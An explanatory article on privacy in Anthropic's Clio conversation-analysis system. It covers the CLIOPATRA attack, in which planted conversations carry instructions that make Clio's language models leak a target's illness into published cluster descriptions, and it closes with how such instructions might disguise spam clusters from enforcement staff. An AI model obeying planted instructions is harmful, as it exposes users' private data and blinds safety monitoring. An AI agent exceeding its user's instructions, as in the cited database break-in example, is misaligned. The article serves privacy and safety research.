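The system was in public beta by late November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that each alert is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or answers. The system can also detect AI agents that exceed their users' instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the monitoring.

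OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about checking requests one at a time. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for risks across several interactions while remaining compatible with zero data retention.

Anthropic does not mention Clio in its announcement, and the new system does not let Anthropic's staff browse clusters of these customers' conversations for harms that nobody had thought to look for. Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic does not use the data to train its models or classifiers. If a classifier repeatedly flagged a hospital's harmless questions about infections, the hospital's staff could dismiss the alerts, but Anthropic could not use those conversations to correct the classifier.

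Sending alerts to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's credentials, but less well when the people who receive the alerts are responsible for the misuse. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain whether it would learn of such a case. It also doesn't describe any comparison between customers, so an attacker who stole credentials from 20 companies and sent only a few requests through each might go unnoticed.

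## Can private information be extracted from Clio's published clusters?

Researchers have extracted private medical details from a laboratory copy of Clio. Auditors tried to identify users from Anthropic's real clusters and failed. The system they tested was harder to attack, but they did not try the same attack, so their result doesn't refute the first one.

The issue has mattered more since August 2026, when Anthropic released the clusters from its pilot with outside researchers. Anyone can now download the clusters and search them for as long as they like, using AI models that improve each year.

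### Why several layers give no guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues ran their 2024 privacy tests of Clio on ordinary conversations, not on ones written to defeat the system. The tests therefore don't measure how well Clio's four privacy layers withstand an attacker, who can look for text that defeats all of them at once. If each layer stopped 90% of private details and their failures were independent, only one detail in 10,000 would get past all four, but that calculation applies only to accidental leaks.

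Even the aggregation threshold, which doesn't rely on Claude's judgement, is vulnerable because it counts accounts and conversations without identifying who created them. If the minimum is 50 and an attacker supplies 49, the published cluster contains one real user.

In *Research highlight* (2026), a blog post, the privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines writes that experts have known for decades that attackers can defeat minimum group sizes by planting records. He argues that people should treat privacy claims like claims about a new encryption method, which nobody takes seriously without a precise account of the attacks the method resists. Desfontaines sells advice on privacy-preserving analyses, but the weakness he describes is real.

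Liu and colleagues, who built Urania at Google, add that Clio's protection is hard to express as a formal guarantee because it depends on how well a language model follows instructions. A newer model might follow them differently.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy sets a limit that doesn't depend on what a model notices. Imagine running an analysis twice, once with a particular conversation and once without it. The analysis includes enough random noise that every possible result is about equally likely either way, so the result reveals little about that conversation. The formal definition is:

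$$\Pr[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

Here $M$ is the analysis, $x$ and $x'$ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and $E$ is any group of possible results. The privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much one conversation can change the probabilities, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions.

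Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbour's conversation about bankruptcy is in the data. If $\delta$ is zero and $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, reading the results can't raise that estimate above 51%. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 the limit is 73%, and with 5 it is 99.3%. These limits hold whatever else the person knows, even if they planted every other conversation in the data.

### An attack on a copy of Clio

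Meenatchi Sundaram Muthu Selva Annamalai, Emiliano De Cristofaro and Peter Kairouz released *CLIOPATRA* in March 2026, and the AI conference NeurIPS later accepted it. Kairouz works at Google and helped develop Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison between Urania and Clio.

The attacker knows a few facts about a target who has asked an AI about an illness. The attacker plants conversations about a similar patient, hoping that Clio will group them with the target's. The planted conversations also contain instructions meant to make Clio's models mention the target's illness in the cluster's description. The attacker then looks for that description in the results.

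The researchers built their own copy of Clio from the published prompts. They used Claude 3 Haiku for the summaries, as Anthropic had in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the cluster descriptions. They added a synthetic medical conversation and 49 planted ones to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, and set the minimum cluster size at 50. They did this for 100 targets, each with one of 47 diseases. The attacker knew the list of diseases and the target's age, gender and one symptom.

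The attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets. Claude guessed correctly for 22% using the same facts but no clusters. The 39% includes some lucky guesses, because the attacker also guessed when the clusters didn't help.

The paper's conclusion gives a higher figure of up to 65%, but this comes from a copy of Clio that used Qwen models instead of Claude. Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for Claude, so the lower figure is more relevant.

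The attack's advantage over guessing also depends on how accurate the guesses are. When the researchers gave the guessing model an example of each disease, its accuracy rose from 22% to 36%. The accuracy of a simpler attack, which searched the descriptions for matching words, rose from 34% to 44%, so its advantage shrank from 12 percentage points to 8.

A cautious version of the attack is more worrying, because an attacker who knows which answers are reliable can do more harm than one who is right more often but can't tell when. This version answered only when a description clearly matched the target and named a disease. When the attacker knew one symptom, it answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Guessing was right for about four of those 17.

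Larger samples gave much better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version reached 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The 2% figure is two targets out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. Each of the pilot's studies used about 250,000 conversations, more than the researchers tested.

One possible objection is that Anthropic's instructions to omit private details list names, places and contact details, but not ages or illnesses. The researchers reply that the instructions end with "and so on" and that *CLIOPATRA* includes a test with a more obvious secret. In that test, the attacker recovered 56 of 100 random access keys for software services, which would have been practically impossible to guess. The summaries had left out the other 44. However, each synthetic user had asked for the key to appear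 unchanged, which made the summary more likely to include it.

### Why the privacy auditor missed the leaks

The researchers separately tested the privacy auditor on 163 clusters from which the cautious attack had extracted a disease. The clusters came from copies of Clio built on four families of models. None received a 1 or 2, so Clio would have removed none of them, and more than half received a 5, the safest rating. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor for every copy made no difference.

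In Anthropic's own test, the auditor was 98% accurate at spotting details such as names and addresses. The descriptions that leaked information contained an age, a gender and some medical facts. The auditor's stated reasons for giving them high privacy ratings were that nobody was named and the conditions were common.

That reasoning holds only if the reader is a stranger. A description of a 47-year-old man with lung cancer and swollen lymph nodes could fit thousands of people, but it reveals the diagnosis to a colleague who knows about the swollen lymph nodes and has filled the rest of the cluster with planted conversations. The auditor is given only the description, which doesn't show what the reader already knows or has planted, so a more capable model would have the same problem.

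### The Imperial College audit

Before releasing the pilot's clusters, Anthropic gave them to privacy specialists at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab. The specialists had two weeks to identify users or find another breach of Anthropic's privacy threat model. Anthropic also gave them $1,000 of Claude credit and offered more if they needed it.

The threat model assumes a "motivated intruder", a competent person who can use public records, social media and the best AI models available. The intruder knows how Clio works and how each study was set up. Four outcomes count as harm:

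- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning such a fact about a small, recognisable group
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

An attack can succeed without narrowing a cluster to one person. For example, Anthropic considers it much more serious to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship to 20 real people than to do the same with a cluster about swimming.

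The auditors did not identify anyone and found no breach. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach, since it didn't reveal who used the tool. But it shows that text from conversations can pass through the summary into the cluster description. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions and to run the auditors' linking method on future releases.

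Readers can also work out some small numbers that Anthropic doesn't publish. If Anthropic reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium frustration, a reader can infer that one showed high frustration. Anthropic considers this harmful only if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

The audit is good evidence that a skilled outsider could not quickly identify users from these clusters. It doesn't show how Clio would handle planted conversations, because Anthropic collected the data before the auditors started. Anthropic also didn't report whether the auditors could check a guess about a user against the real conversations. The attack researchers knew the right answers because they had invented the patients, but they never tested Anthropic's own system.

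### Would planting conversations work in practice?

Anthropic considers the attack possible but thinks the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It announces the dates a study sampled only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in the random sample, form a large enough cluster and get past automated and human review.

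*CLIOPATRA* answers several of these points. An attacker who doesn't know the minimum cluster size, or who expects sampling to drop some planted conversations, can plant more. To get past reviewers, the researchers disguised the leak as an ordinary academic request. With Claude, this version worked for 25% of targets, almost as many as the undisguised one, but they report no test with human reviewers. They also argue that a privacy promise should protect every user, so even a few leaks that are certain are a serious failure.

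However, planting more conversations makes Claude less likely to read the target's summary. With 1,000 planted among 100,000, about 9% of targets ended up in the same cluster as the planted conversations. But Claude reads only 50 summaries from a cluster when it writes the description, so the target's summary had about a 5% chance of being read. The attack could therefore work for fewer than one target in 200.

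Random sampling is a stronger defence, because the attacker can't make Anthropic select the target's conversation. If a study sampled 2.5% of conversations, an attack on a single conversation would work about once in 2,000 attempts at the 2% success rate from the largest test. Someone who discussed the same illness in 20 conversations would be more exposed, with a 40% chance that at least one was sampled.

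Higher minimums would also make the attack harder. Under the 2025 rule of at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts, an attacker would need 249 accounts. If one conversation in 40 was sampled, they would also have to plant about 20,000 conversations. The target's summary would have a 10% chance of being among the 50 that Claude reads.

Anthropic is therefore probably right that the attack is a poor way to learn about an ordinary user. Its argument is weaker for a politician or dissident, whose secrets might justify the expense. The argument also depends on the cost of the attack, which can change, rather than on a limit to what the clusters can reveal.

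Anthropic published some of Clio's clusters with its 2025 economic research. In March 2026, Desfontaines suggested that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because he mistakenly believed that Anthropic did not publish its clusters.

### What a formal guarantee costs

Urania adds noise at several stages. It finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, then adds noise to each cluster's size and discards clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model assigns each conversation up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and passes only the most common keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description. That model receives no conversation summaries, so it can't repeat private details from them.

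Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by their simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The total budgets below are the sums of the amounts they assigned to each stage:

| Total privacy budget (ε) | Topics kept | Clusters | A 50% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 91% | Not given | 100% |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 | Over 99.99% |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 | Over 99.99% |
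| 8 | 27% | Not given | 99.97% |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 | 99.3% |

Even the strictest setting, which lost more than 90% of the topics, offered only a weak theoretical guarantee. Real attacks may be much less successful than the last column allows. When Urania used Claude, the cautious attack's answers were right 48% of the time at a budget of 25 and 65% of the time at a budget of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust a match.

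The remaining descriptions were also vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. An AI judge still preferred Urania's descriptions in 62–70% of comparisons, though Liu and colleagues suspect that people would mind the missing detail more.

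A much stronger guarantee is possible with enough data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, ran Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They used a total privacy budget of at most 0.04 and still obtained about 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

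Noise distorts large clusters less because it doesn't grow with the data. If the whole privacy budget of 0.04 were used on one count, the noise would change it by about 25 conversations on average. That would badly distort a cluster of 100 but barely affect one of 2,500, roughly the average here. Tucker-Ray and colleagues didn't compare their results with a version without noise, so it is unclear which topics they lost.

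Their guarantee also protects each conversation separately, not everything a user wrote. For someone with 30 conversations about an illness, the effective budget would be up to 30 times larger, or 1.2, and a 50% suspicion could rise to 77%. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes another system, in which a model answers set questions about each conversation inside secure hardware and analysts see only noisy totals. According to slides published by USENIX, that system applies a single budget of 1 to all of a user's data when it discovers new labels.

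### What the noise would hide from a safeguards team

The formula would protect a spammer's conversations in the same way as a patient's. Suppose staff have an alarm that goes off by mistake in 1% of samples with no spam campaign. If a campaign adds $m$ conversations and $\delta$ is zero, the chance of an alarm can be at most:

$$e^{m\varepsilon} \times 1\%$$

At the Gemini study's privacy budget of 0.04, a campaign of 10 conversations could raise the chance of an alarm to at most 1.5%. The maximum is 7.4% for 50 conversations and 55% for 100. Beyond about 115 conversations, the formula sets no limit, though a real alarm might still miss the campaign. Staff could therefore find large campaigns but not small ones, no matter how they analysed the results.

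Protecting each user as a whole would hide a reseller even better. With a privacy budget of 1 per user, a single account could raise the chance of an alarm from 1% to at most 2.7%, even if it sent 50,000 requests.

Urania's keyword list creates another problem for safeguards. If no keyword fits a new kind of scam, the cluster of conversations about it will probably get a vague title about business or technology. Urania can also take keywords from the conversations themselves, but only those common enough to stand out from the noise added for privacy.

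A newer method, described in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers much of the lost detail for analysts who already know what to ask. It sorts conversations into detailed categories chosen to suit a list of questions, then publishes an artificial table with similar statistics. With a privacy budget of 1, the table provided correct answers to 63% of factual questions about WildChat, compared with 6% for Urania's clusters. The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues designed it for this task.

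SHIP could help Anthropic publish figures on known kinds of misuse, but it is less suited to finding harms that nobody predicted. Chen and colleagues leave the discovery of unexpected patterns to future work, and rare categories can fall below the privacy threshold and be lost unless a model suggests them.

### Why enforcement results are a different case

The attack works only if the attacker can read the descriptions. Anthropic restricts the results of safety runs to a small number of authorised staff, so an outsider who planted conversations would learn nothing. Staff who can open the conversations don't need the attack to discover a user's illness. The main privacy risks in enforcement are that staff misuse their access or that someone steals the results.

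The attack could matter more inside Anthropic if an employee could read research clusters but not conversations. The researchers suggest that such an employee might discover a user's secret with help from an outsider who planted conversations.

Differential privacy would also undermine enforcement, since staff need to find particular accounts. Anthropic could instead add noise only to the clusters it publishes and keep exact results for the few people who investigate abuse. The Safeguards team would lose nothing, but outside researchers would have less detail for checking Anthropic's claims.

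Planted instructions might also help spammers evade enforcement. The researchers used them to make Clio describe a medical cluster as a harmless academic request, so a spammer might be able to disguise a spam cluster too, though the researchers did not test this. A misleading title could keep staff from opening the conversations.
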